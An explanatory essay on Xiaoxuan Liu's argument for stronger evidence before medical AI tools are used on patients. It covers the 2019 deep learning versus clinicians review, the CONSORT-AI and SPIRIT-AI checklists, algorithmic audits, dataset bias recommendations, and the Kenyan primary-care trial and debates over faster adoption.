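# Xiaoxuan Liu's argument for higher evidence standards in medical AI

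## What did the 2019 review find, and what did Liu conclude from it?

Xiaoxuan (Xiao) Liu is a doctor and researcher who argues that health services should not rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) tool until someone has tested it properly, on patients, in conditions close to real care. She trained in medicine at the University of Birmingham, worked as an eye doctor in Britain's National Health Service and as a health scientist at Apple, and now holds an honorary post at Birmingham and leads health research at Microsoft AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *Dr Xiaoxuan Liu MBChB, PhD*. During her doctorate, from 2017 to 2021, she led the clinical validation of an automated scanning technique that measures inflammation inside the eye.

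Liu's argument reached a wide public in September 2019, when *The Lancet Digital Health* published a review of which she was first author. The review compared health professionals with deep learning, a form of AI in which a many-layered network learns to recognise patterns from large numbers of examples, in this case medical images. The two performed about equally well, and this result made headlines. Liu and her co-authors were at least as interested in how few of the studies could support such a comparison.

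### The vocabulary of testing

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Neither is very informative alone, because a test that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

The source of the test cases also matters. In internal validation, developers test a model on cases held back from the training dataset, so the hospital, period and mix of patients are the same in both. In external validation, they test the finished model on patients from a source not used to build it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review in which most deep learning models did worse on external data, with almost a quarter of the studies reporting scores falling by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

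Much research on diagnostic AI reuses old records. In a prospective study, researchers instead plan the study in advance and follow patients forward in time. In a randomised trial, they assign patients or clinicians by chance to care with or without the tool and compare what happens. Because chance makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect, a randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether a tool does patients any good.

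### The review and its numbers

In *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*, Liu, Faes and colleagues (2019) asked how accurately deep learning models classify disease from medical images compared with health professionals. They searched four databases for studies of any disease published between 1 January 2012 and 6 June 2019. They excluded studies of waveform data, such as heart tracings, and of segmentation, in which a model outlines a structure in an image without deciding whether disease is present. The review had no funding. Most of its seventeen authors came from hospitals and universities, but some were from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

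The search returned 31,587 records, of which 82 studies, describing 147 patient cohorts, met the inclusion criteria. Sixty-nine studies gave enough data for a contingency table, a two-by-two count of the ill and healthy patients a test flagged or cleared, from which sensitivity and specificity can be calculated. Across the 69, mean sensitivity was 79.1% and mean specificity was 88.3%, but these means don't show how well any particular tool performed, because sensitivity ranged from 9.7% to 100% and specificity from 38.9% to 100%.

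Only 25 of the 82 studies included an external validation, and only 14 of those 25 tested the models and the professionals on the same sample. A shared sample matters because otherwise one side may simply have had the easier cases. Liu and colleagues took the contingency table with the highest accuracy from each of the 14 and pooled the results:

| | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
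|---|---|---|
| Deep learning models | 87.0% (83.0–90.2) | 92.5% (85.1–96.4) |
| Health professionals | 86.4% (79.9–91.0) | 90.5% (80.6–95.7) |

A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The two sensitivities differ by 0.6 of a percentage point, but the interval around the professionals' figure is about eleven points wide. The models might therefore be several points better or several points worse than the professionals, and the results of the 14 studies were too imprecise to show which. The figures are also best cases, because the review used only the most accurate result from any study that reported several.

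### Why near-equality did not settle the matter

Liu and colleagues called the diagnostic performance of deep learning models and health-care professionals "equivalent". In the next sentence they wrote that "a major finding of the review" was that few studies validated their results externally or compared the models and professionals on the same sample. They also warned that poor reporting made the accuracy figures hard to interpret. The problems behind their caution do not all shift those figures in the same direction.

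Some of the flaws can make an algorithm look more accurate than it is. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines' Adherence in Nephrology* cites the review for the point that internal validation overestimates accuracy, for clinicians as well as for algorithms, and 57 of the 82 studies used only internal validation. Missing data can also inflate accuracy, and most of the studies did not report it, according to *Artificial intelligence may be as effective as health professionals at diagnosing disease* (2019), the University of Birmingham press release that accompanied the review. For example, a clinic might give a tool the scans of 100 ill patients. If 20 scans are too blurred for the tool to read and it flags 70 of the other 80, researchers who leave out the blurred scans without saying so can report a sensitivity of 87.5%, although the tool flagged only 70% of the ill patients.

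The comparison was also unfair to the doctors. Only four studies gave the professionals the clinical information they would normally use to reach a diagnosis. A radiologist reading a chest scan would usually know the patient's age and symptoms and why a colleague asked for the scan. Without this information, the radiologist is doing a task closer to the algorithm's than to their usual work, so a tie doesn't show that the algorithm would match a radiologist who had it.

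The studies often assessed deep learning in isolation, which could understate its benefit as easily as overstate it. Paul Leeson, a professor of cardiovascular medicine at Oxford who also founded a heart-imaging AI company, addressed this in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at the effectiveness of AI*, a set of comments gathered for journalists. He argued that clinicians are unlikely to compete head-to-head with AI and will instead combine its results with everything else they know about the patient. Comparing a tool's accuracy with a doctor's doesn't measure how the tool affects the doctor's decisions. A tool that only matches a doctor might still help if the two make different mistakes, but it might also do harm if the doctor defers to it when it is wrong.

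Leeson also objected that the reviewers had to "lump together" quite different medical problems and types of imaging. The 25 externally validated studies did cover 13 specialties, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Lancet: Many AI studies lack quality and depth* reported, and only breast cancer and skin cancers had more than three studies each. An 87% figure pooled over eye disease and cancer fairly summarizes a literature, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether to buy a particular product.

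Few of the studies tested the tools prospectively in real clinical settings. When a study uses old records, a clinician has already decided whom to scan, and a researcher has decided which scans to keep. Nobody acts on the tool's answer, so it can't affect the patient. The review team held that establishing even diagnostic accuracy, let alone benefit, requires comparisons "in patients, not just datasets".

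### From a test score to a clinic

Suppose we wave all these problems away and grant that a tool really does have a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 92.5%, everywhere and for everyone. What will a positive result from it mean? That depends on how common the disease is among the people who take the test. If a share *p* of them are ill, then the share of positive results that are right is

(sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

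In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half of them ill, the tool would flag 435 of the 500 ill patients and wrongly flag about 38 of the 500 healthy ones (7.5%). About 92% of its positive results would be right, so a doctor could reasonably take each one seriously.

If the same tool screens 10,000 people, of whom 1 in 100 is ill, it still flags 87 of the 100 ill people. But it also wrongly flags 7.5% of the 9,900 healthy people, or about 743. Only 87 of the roughly 830 positive results are correct, or about 10%, even though the tool hasn't changed.

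Small errors in the specificity estimate greatly change how many false alarms a follow-up clinic must staff for. If specificity is 85.1%, the bottom of the review's confidence interval, there are about 1,475 false alarms and fewer than 6% of positive results are correct. If it is 96.4%, the top of the interval, there are about 356 false alarms and close to 20% of positive results are correct.

The same arithmetic applies to human readers. With the professionals' pooled figures, about 8% of positive results in the screening case would be correct, so the example gives no reason to prefer the doctor. It does show how much a hospital still has to find out after reading the test score. The hospital needs to know whether 87 correct positives justify 743 false alarms, which may be acceptable if the follow-up is a second photograph of the eye, but perhaps not if it is a biopsy. It also needs to know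 whether doctors would have found most of the 87 cases anyway, and whether finding them earlier changes patients' outcomes. A hospital can't learn any of this from sensitivity and specificity, even when researchers have measured them perfectly.

That autumn, Liu and the other members of an international group on trial reporting wrote in a *Nature Medicine* comment that good diagnostic accuracy "does not necessarily translate to improved patient outcomes" (Liu, Rivera and colleagues, 2019, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials evaluating artificial intelligence interventions are needed*). They wanted prospective trials that test the tool where clinicians would use it and take patient outcomes as the main measure. Livia Faes of Moorfields Eye Hospital, the review's second author, went further in the press release and asked for randomised trials. Faes said there were "hardly any" in which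 clinicians acted on an algorithm's decision. A count from the same year supports Faes. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, reported that in May 2019 the main American trial registry listed 316 trials of AI in health, of which 62 were complete and seven had published results. That paper set out CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting such trials, and its drafters drew on the 2019 review for their first list of items.

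### Headlines and reactions

The University of Birmingham wrote in the title of its own press release that AI "may" match humans at diagnosing disease. Other outlets dropped the "may". Chief Healthcare Executive titled its article *AI Is as Effective as Humans at Diagnosing Disease* (2019) and put the caveat about same-sample comparisons in the line underneath. Readers who stopped at the headline learned only the finding that the review team was least willing to rely on.

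Alastair Denniston, the Birmingham eye specialist who led the research, told the press that within a "handful of high-quality studies" deep learning did match health professionals, and added that it "did not substantially out-perform human diagnosis". Denniston also said that the team had reviewed over 20,500 articles and that under 1% were robust enough in design and reporting for independent reviewers to have high confidence in their claims. (The paper's larger figure of 31,587 probably includes duplicates, since the four databases overlap.)

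The "under 1%" figure is a misleading measure of the quality of the research. David Curtis, a geneticist at University College London, went too far when he told the Science Media Centre that only 14 of more than 20,000 studies were good enough to use, and that almost all published work on AI for medical imaging "can be safely ignored". According to the paper's abstract, a study had to compare deep learning with professionals at classifying disease from images to be included. Most of the discarded articles were probably about something else, and the review did not assess their quality. The fairer denominator is the 82 studies that did make the comparison. About 30% of those had external validation and 17% also used a shared sample, which is still poor.

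Other outside experts thought the press had focused on the wrong finding. The statistician Franz Kiraly said the real news was the generally "shoddy" standard of evaluation. David Spiegelhalter, who then chaired a Cambridge centre on communicating risk, urged clinicians and the people who buy health services to ask what deep learning "actually" adds to clinical practice.

Tessa Cook, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the commentary published alongside the review. Cook doubted that anyone could usefully compare AI with a physician working in the real world, where data are "messy, elusive, and imperfect", and worried that readers would take the result to mean that machines diagnose better than people. Cook concluded that "AI is no worse than humans, but the data are sparse", and that it might be too soon to tell. This verdict is more guarded than "equivalent" and, given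 the wide confidence intervals, probably better.

In the press release, Liu described an "inherent tension" between wanting to use new tests that might save lives and the duty to gather good evidence on how they perform in care. She was right to acknowledge the case for early use, because if a tool works, some patients go without it during each further year of study. She still favored gathering the evidence because, she said, poor study design lets in bias, and bias produces "exaggerated claims of good performance" that fail to hold up in the real world. The review supports the point about poor design well. It gives less direct support to the point about real-world performance, because the reviewers collected accuracy figures and did not follow any tool into a hospital to see whether its performance fell. In 2019 there was good reason to suspect that these tools would disappoint in practice,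 and trials were the way to check.

### The models of 2012 to 2019

The review covers the imaging models of its time, which typically did one narrow job, such as deciding whether a photograph of a mole showed cancer. None resembled the general-purpose language models that now answer medical questions. The 87% therefore does not measure how accurate current systems are, and the tie with doctors does not show an upper limit on AI performance. In 2019, Curtis made the related point that imaging ought to be one of the easiest areas for deep learning, so success there did not mean that AI would be useful elsewhere in medicine.

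The 2019 review's criticism of the evidence is less dated than its figures. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, a later review of the same field, again found that many studies relied on internal validation and that few compared algorithms with expert clinicians. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* searched for studies from 2022 to 2025 that reported both internal and external validation. Only six met its criteria, and all six used existing data. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, which covered a broader set of health applications, found external or multicentre validation in 5.5% of records and randomised evaluation in 5.8%.

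## What does Liu ask for before an AI tool is used on patients?

After the 2019 review, Liu worked with large groups of co-authors on guidance about how to report trials of AI tools, look for the tools' errors and describe the data behind them. Liu described an "urgent evidence gap" in the abstract of a December 2020 talk, *Improving the Quality of Evidence for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, and offered new reporting guidelines as the response. But reporting guidelines list what researchers must disclose about a study, so they can't supply evidence where no study has been done.

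### The 2020 trial checklists

Medical journals already had CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials that dates from 1996 and had 25 items in its 2010 version. SPIRIT, a sister checklist from 2013, covers trial protocols, in which researchers set out their methods before they start. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* explains that funders, regulators and ethics committees judge a trial by its protocol, and that readers can later compare the plan with the published results. In September 2020, Liu's group published an AI extension to each checklist: SPIRIT-AI for protocols and CONSORT-AI for results.

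Liu and colleagues chose the contents of CONSORT-AI by a Delphi process, in which experts vote on proposals over several rounds. They started with 29 candidate items and invited 169 experts to rate them. The 103 who responded in the first round included doctors, statisticians, computer scientists, company representatives, regulators and patients, and they proposed 12 more items. In January 2020, 31 of the participants met in Birmingham for two days to discuss and vote on all 41 items. Each item needed 80% support to be included. An item on poor-quality inputs failed at 77%, then passed at 97% after the group reworded it. The final version of CONSORT-AI had 14 new items.

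This process recorded what a broad group of experts thought worth reporting, but it doesn't show that reporting these things makes tools safer. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they had few completed trials to learn from.

Several items address ways software differs from a drug. Developers keep updating their software, so authors must state which version they tested. According to the accompanying explanation, they should also report whether the version changed during the trial and whether it matches the one in earlier studies. Without these details, a hospital might buy version 3 based on a trial of version 1.

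Authors must also give entry criteria for the data as well as for the patients, since a patient may qualify for a trial even if her scan does not. They must report how they assessed and handled poor inputs such as blurred scans, because leaving these out without saying so can inflate a tool's sensitivity. As *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* points out, this helps readers distinguish tools that work only in ideal conditions from more robust ones.

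One item requires authors to state whether users helped prepare the input, for example by choosing which part of a tissue slide to analyse, and how much expertise they needed. Another requires them to explain how the output affected care. If a skin cancer tool gives a percentage, readers need to know whether doctors cut out the mole at 50% or at 80%.

Authors can meet the items on errors and code access without analyzing errors or sharing code. They must describe any analysis they did of the tool's errors or justify not doing one, and they must state whether and how other people can access the tool or its code.

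The whole checklist has the same limit. A team can complete every item honestly for a small and badly designed trial, and the checklist doesn't apply to a developer who never runs one. *Going on up to the SPIRIT in AI* (Wicks, Liu and Denniston, 2020) raises this doubt in its subtitle, which asks whether the new guidelines will improve the rigour of trials. They might do so indirectly, since a team that has to explain why it didn't look for errors may decide that looking is easier.

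Liu and colleagues called the 14 items a minimum. They encouraged investigators to compare error rates across groups of patients but did not make this an item. They also left out systems that keep learning after installation, because they knew of no real examples in health care.

### The 2022 audit

Two years later, Liu, Glocker and colleagues set out a method for error analysis in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022). They wanted evaluators to look for the worst mistake a tool could make as well as its best performance. They adapted a five-step procedure that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had devised for AI in general. Their running example is a tool that detects hip fractures on X-rays, which the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a co-author, had audited.

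The audit's steps are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. In scoping, the auditors write down the tool's purpose and intended benefits. The hip tool was meant to find fractures so that an orthopaedic team could admit the patient, and its intended benefits included quicker surgery and less unnecessary imaging. The auditors also name any outcomes so bad that they should never happen.

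Next, the auditors map the tool's place in the patient's care and list what could go wrong before, during and after its use. They then rank the risks. In the hip audit, they scored each risk from 1 to 4 for both severity, where 4 meant possible injury or death, and frequency, where 4 meant several times a day. Auditors use the combined score to decide what to investigate first. Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark.

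The third step is to gather documents, test data and earlier evaluations. The tool's training data are a low priority because a model can make almost no errors on them and still do badly in a hospital. Running new cases through the tool is more useful, and Liu and colleagues say that developers should give hospitals a way to do this.

Testing comes next and has three parts. The first is to go through the tool's wrong answers and look for a pattern. In the hip audit, patients with abnormal bones or joints often appeared among the errors. The images weren't labelled for this, so the auditors labelled all such hips in the dataset. The tool was wrong in 50% of them, compared with 2.5% of cases overall. A standard breakdown by age and sex could easily have missed this.

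The second part is subgroup testing, in which the auditors choose groups in advance, based on patient characteristics or their knowledge of the task. In one of the paper's examples, a model meant to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had partly learned to detect chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one. It therefore performed worse on untreated patients, who had the most to gain from a diagnosis.

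In the third part, adversarial testing, the auditors alter inputs or look for hard cases to find out what makes the tool fail. Other researchers had used such tests to show that the left and right markers on an X-ray, or the position of the patient's shoulders, could mislead a model for detecting COVID-19.

Finally, in the reflection stage, the auditors decide what to do. Developers can retrain the model, change the cut-off for a positive result, or narrow the model's stated purpose. Hospitals can't change the model, but they can add human checks, use a different process for some patients, or stop using the tool. They can also agree beforehand to withdraw it immediately if its performance falls below a set level. For the hip tool, the proposed response was closer monitoring, and possibly excluding patients with deformed bones if more data confirmed the problem. Liu and colleagues noted that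 such exclusions may create a two-tier service, with worse care for the excluded group.

The hip case is good evidence that a low overall error rate can hide a serious failure. It is weaker evidence that ordinary hospitals could do such audits, since an expert in the method did this one. Liu and colleagues left open who should do the audits and noted that few people have both the clinical and technical skills needed. They also said that hospitals rarely monitor the accuracy of their human readers in this way, and they wanted that to change too.

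They meant the audit to be used both before and after a tool enters care. In *AI in health*, a University of Birmingham press article on the paper, Denniston said the paper contained "specific requirements" to assess performance in different groups of people. Those requirements apply to anyone who follows the procedure, but the paper does not make it mandatory.

### How an average hides a failing subgroup

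Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 of them in group A and 100 in group B. A tool has a sensitivity of 92% in group A and 60% in group B, so it flags 828 patients in A and 60 in B, or 888 in total. The developer can truthfully report an overall sensitivity of 88.8%, slightly better than the pooled figure for deep learning in the 2019 review.

The tool misses 72 patients in group A and 40 in group B. Group B has a tenth of the patients but more than a third of the missed cases. Even if the tool missed every patient in group B, its overall sensitivity would still be 82.8%.

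Now suppose a hospital in another city uses the tool, and half of its patients with the disease belong to group B. Sensitivity there is 76%. To the staff, the tool will seem to have got worse, although it hasn't changed. External validation at this hospital would reveal a problem, but it would take a subgroup analysis to show which group it affects.

However, subgroup analysis needs enough patients. With 100 patients in group B, a result of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%, which is well below 92%. With only 10 patients, 6 of them flagged by the tool, the interval would run from about 26% to 88%, and the developer could conclude very little. Looking at many small groups also produces some alarming results by chance, so Liu and colleagues treat the subgroup results of an audit as leads to confirm in a larger sample. Honest reporting can't make up for a small sample, so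 studies need to recruit more patients from group B.

### STANDING Together

The calculation above is impossible if the dataset doesn't record who belongs to group B. STANDING Together, a project that ran from December 2021 to November 2023, addressed this problem. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), on which Liu is last author, presents the project's 29 recommendations. It describes an algorithm for allocating health care that used past spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients had historically received too few resources, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

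Eighteen recommendations are for people who create and publish datasets. They should provide a plain-language summary, explain where the data came from and say which groups are present and which are missing. They should also report how many entries are recorded as "unknown" or "other", and warn users about measurements that may be less accurate for some patients. For example, pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen through the skin, overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin, so a model trained on these readings may repeat the error.

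The other 11 are for people who use the datasets to build or test a tool. They should identify in advance the groups for whom the tool might work badly, report its performance in each group with a measure of uncertainty, and then check other groups in case they missed one. If they find a gap, they should describe the clinical risk and how they will manage it. In the example above, the developer would publish the 92% and the 60% separately and present the difference as a risk to patients in group B.

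Alderman and colleagues deliberately did not list the groups that everyone must check, because these vary by disease and by place (caste may matter in one country but not in another). They also did not say how large a gap makes a tool unfit for use, so a developer could follow all 29 recommendations and still sell the tool in the example.

The project's headline figure is more than 350 contributors from 58 countries. The country count is generous because it includes people who looked at the drafts on the project's website. The first round of voting had 194 participants from 25 countries, and the second had 106. A meeting of 26 people settled the final items. The online rounds removed no items, and Alderman and colleagues acknowledged that tired respondents may accept most of what they see. The consultation was still wide by the field's standards, and much larger than the one behind CONSORT-AI.

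A year later, Laws and Cockburn (2025) reported in *Data Fit for Health Equity* that Britain's Medical Research Council and the medical device regulators of Britain and Australia had acknowledged the recommendations. Laws and Cockburn still described the recommendations as best-practice guidance, with practical tools for applying them yet to come. They also warned that full adoption could be expensive for health systems already short of money.

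### Which of these are conditions for use?

Alderman and colleagues wrote that regulators or funders might make the recommendations compulsory, but that this was "entirely at their discretion". Regulators and funders have similar discretion over the rest of Liu's guidance. The table lists the four things Liu has argued for since 2019.

| Demand | What Liu and co-authors asked for | Is it a condition of use? |
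|---|---|---|
| External validation | In 2019, testing on outside data; in the audit, a way for hospitals to test a tool on their own cases | No, a recommendation |
| Prospective trials | In 2019, trials that measure patient outcomes; in 2020, checklists for planning and reporting them | No, and the checklists apply only to trials that somebody chooses to run |
| Transparent reporting | Full disclosure of trial methods, errors and the limits of datasets | No, though a journal, funder or regulator can insist on it |
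| Subgroup analysis | Encouragement in CONSORT-AI, a step in the audit, a recommendation in STANDING Together | No, although the request has become firmer over time |

Liu's guidelines do not require a randomised trial before a hospital can use an AI tool. Liu has argued for such evidence, and the CONSORT-AI paper opens with the growing recognition that AI tools need "rigorous, prospective evaluation" to show their effect on health. But the paper gives this as the reason for having a checklist, and no item on the checklist requires it.

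Regulators and health bodies, rather than Liu, set the conditions an AI tool must meet. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technologies, has evidence standards for digital tools that require stronger evidence for riskier tools. This is sensible, because a tool that sends appointment reminders shouldn't need as much evidence as one that rules out cancer. CONSORT-AI uses the same items for every trial, whatever the tool's risk. Liu has had connections with these bodies. Her declaration of interests in the STANDING Together paper lists funding from NICE and from Britain's medical device regulator, without naming the projects, and the group behind CONSORT-AI included people from both organisations and from the American regulator. These connections don't establish that Liu wrote any of NICE's standards.

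### Did the checklists change practice?

In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) looked at 65 randomised trials published in the two years after CONSORT-AI. Liu was again the last author. They measured each trial's concordance, the share of checklist items covered in its report. The checklist has 51 items, 37 from the older CONSORT checklist and 14 specific to AI.

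The 65 trials had a median concordance of 90% with CONSORT-AI, although only 10 cited it and 41 cited no reporting guideline. Of the 52 journals that published the trials, two required authors to use CONSORT-AI and one recommended it.

The 90% also flatters the trials, because some items are hard to leave out. Every trial stated what the AI tool was for and what output it gave, and it would be difficult to write an intelligible paper otherwise. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as reported if it did not apply to the trial, which raises the scores further. The items that authors often left out were among the most important for anyone deciding whether to use the tool:

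| Item | Concordance |
|---|---|
| Version of the algorithm | 20% |
| Access to the full trial protocol | 31% |
| Access to the tool or its code | 42% |
| Handling of poor-quality inputs | 63% |
| Entry criteria for the input data | 74% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% |

A trial report could omit the version, the access statement, both input items and the error analysis, and still score 46 out of 51, or 90%.

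Trials that cited CONSORT-AI had a median concordance of 96%, against 92% for those that cited only the older CONSORT and 84% for those that cited no guideline. Of the six trials that reported all 14 AI items, five had used the CONSORT-AI checklist. We can't tell from these figures whether the checklist improved reporting or whether careful authors were more likely to look for a checklist.

In journals that required the older CONSORT checklist, trials had a median concordance of 86% with the AI items, compared with 79% in journals that required no guideline. The older checklist doesn't contain those items, so it can't have prompted researchers to report them. Martindale and colleagues suggest that the journals requiring it may have stricter editors.

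The review also didn't compare these trials with any from before September 2020, so it can't show whether reporting improved after the checklist came out. Within the two years, later trials did no better than earlier ones, and any trend was weak and downward. Many of the trials must have been under way before the checklist existed. Liu, who led the work on CONSORT-AI, was one of the two people who scored the AI items. That probably helped the team interpret them correctly, but a check by an outside group would be more convincing.

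Concordance also doesn't measure how well the researchers looked for failures. The further review planned in the 2024 protocol *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* would come closer by recording which trials describe subgroup results and exploratory error analysis.

Members of the CONSORT-AI group had written to the editors of more than 110 medical journals after publication, but uptake was still low. Martindale and colleagues proposed a simpler approach. Authors would tick a box for the study type when submitting a paper, and the journal's system would provide the right checklist.

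## What do people who want faster adoption argue, and how well do the replies hold?

Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School and edits the journal *NEJM AI*, thinks people often judge medical AI against the wrong standard. He made the case in an October 2024 article, "Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have", and again on the Microsoft Research podcast *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, hosted by the organisation's president, Peter Lee. Most people in this dispute, including Kohane and Liu's group, argue mainly in separate papers and interviews, and few answer an opponent by name.

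### The cost of waiting

Kohane wants to compare AI with "the medicine we have today", not with the medicine we would like to have. He says the primary care practices of Boston's biggest health system are closed to new patients, and even junior doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital can't find a doctor of their own. A patient with a rash and a six-month wait will ask a chatbot anyway, and a regulator who keeps a decent tool out of the clinic doesn't get that patient a careful doctor any sooner.

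Kohane similarly argues that he has no way to measure the biases of 100,000 doctors and no practical way to change them, but that he can cheaply measure an AI system's biases and correct some of them. He also warns against regulation that "locks down the present".

This is a good argument about what to compare AI with, but it doesn't show whether AI does better, and one of Kohane's own examples is a reason to check. He and his colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, whether a short boy with low growth hormone levels should receive the hormone. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) also describes the case. Told to answer as a specialist in children's hormones, the model recommended treatment. Told to answer as an insurer, it recommended against treatment, and Kohane thought the second answer was scientifically better. A hospital that knew only the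 model's exam score would not know that its advice could change with the role it was given. In December 2025, Kohane still called for a new form of oversight centred on patients, according to the episode summary in NEJM Group's *NEJM AI Grand Rounds*.

Liu had already acknowledged in 2019 that waiting for evidence has a downside. The best reply from her side is that a randomised trial can make the comparison Kohane asks for, because the control group gets the care that people actually get. She and her colleagues have since helped run such a trial in a place where doctors are far scarcer than in Boston.

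### The Kenyan primary-care trial

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether a language model could help these officers. Liu co-authored the paper and helped design and supervise the trial.

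The tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic record at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. It passes the officer's notes to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and returns suggestions with a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore them. The trial team randomised 103 officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned from the tool in one consultation would carry that knowledge into the next.

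The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had used the tool.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The busiest clinic treated 23% of the tool group but only 9% of the controls. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse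 than it is.

The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to confirm a more modest benefit. By the same kind of calculation, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 36,000 patients and about four times as many officers.

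The panel also rated the records of 2,000 consultations. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool, for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The press release's title, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is a generous summary of the results. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have been rating GPT-4o's writing. The trial team also found no significant improvement in the specific decisions it examined, such as prescribing antibiotics for fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure.

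A test of GPT-4o's accuracy on written cases could not have revealed any of this, or shown what officers do with good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. In 72% of the cases, the panel thought the officer's decision whether to follow the advice was not clinically justified. A better model might therefore do little for patients until somebody works out why officers often don't fully follow good advice.

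The safety evidence is reassuring but limited. Six patients died and 27 went into hospital during the study, and the reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. In the press release, co-author Alastair Denniston said the trial showed that AI "can be integrated safely" into clinical work. Agweyu and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, warning that the trial could not detect rare harms and that the lack of a difference does not establish equal safety.

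For a network like Penda that treats 100,000 patients a year, the central estimate is that each year without the tool means 500 extra treatment failures, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1,300 extra to 100 fewer. Running the model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Although the result is not statistically significant, a manager with these figures could sensibly switch the tool on now, which supports Kohane's case. But the manager has the figures only because somebody ran the trial, and they apply to urban clinics with regular audits. Richard Riley, a Birmingham statistician on the team, said in the press release that researchers still need to evaluate whether the findings carry over to richer countries.

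### Early adoption with monitoring

Even people who like trials worry that they take too long. Carey Goldberg, a journalist who wrote a book on medical AI with Kohane and Lee, said on their podcast that a rule that makes sense today may not make sense in six months. Trial results could become outdated in the same way. If developers replace their models every few months, a hospital that waits for a trial will always be reading about an old product. On this view, the hospital would do better to adopt early and monitor the results closely.

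Kohane has proposed a monitoring system called MedLog, which would record the context of each AI-assisted decision, the exact version of the model and the data it received. He compares it to an aircraft's flight recorder. If a patient died, investigators could see what information the system had. They might also notice from the log, before any death, that a practice was "turning a little weird". His example is a system that sets a drug's dose 20% too high without anyone noticing, so that complications rise from 1% of patients to 5%.

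MedLog would probably catch that. Among 500 patients, a hospital would expect five complications but see about 25. MedLog would be much less useful for detecting small effects, like those the Kenyan trial was designed to find. If Penda had given the tool to any officer who wanted it, the log might have shown a failure rate of 2.2% among users and 2.0% among everyone else, and a manager might have concluded that the tool was slightly harmful. The adjusted comparison suggests the opposite. Officers who volunteer for a new tool may also differ from their colleagues in skill or in the patients they see, and random assignment removes such differences on average, while logging does not.

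What a hospital chooses to monitor also matters. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, had studied an almost identical version of the tool over 39,849 visits to Penda clinics. They found that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of them worked for Penda. A hospital that tracked only errors would have called the tool a success and might have expected healthier patients, but the later trial measured patients' outcomes and could not confirm a benefit.

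Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone may soon give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. They base this partly on AI's performance at core medical tasks, which they say already equals or exceeds that of physicians. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji gives one of the few direct replies in this debate. He says decades of work on improving the quality of care give reason for caution about the link between good processes and good outcomes. Researchers in that field measure processes, such as whether a doctor orders the recommended test, separately from outcomes, and the Kenyan result illustrates why.

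Denniston suggests the gap arises because many people who visit a primary care clinic would get better anyway, so even a real improvement in a clinician's reasoning may change few outcomes. This is plausible, but it creates a problem for Liu's side, because detecting small effects takes very large trials, and nobody can run one for every tool, let alone every version. Agweyu and colleagues say that a trial able to detect modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions might need more than 100,000 patients, and they call it an open question what a trial of such a general tool should measure.

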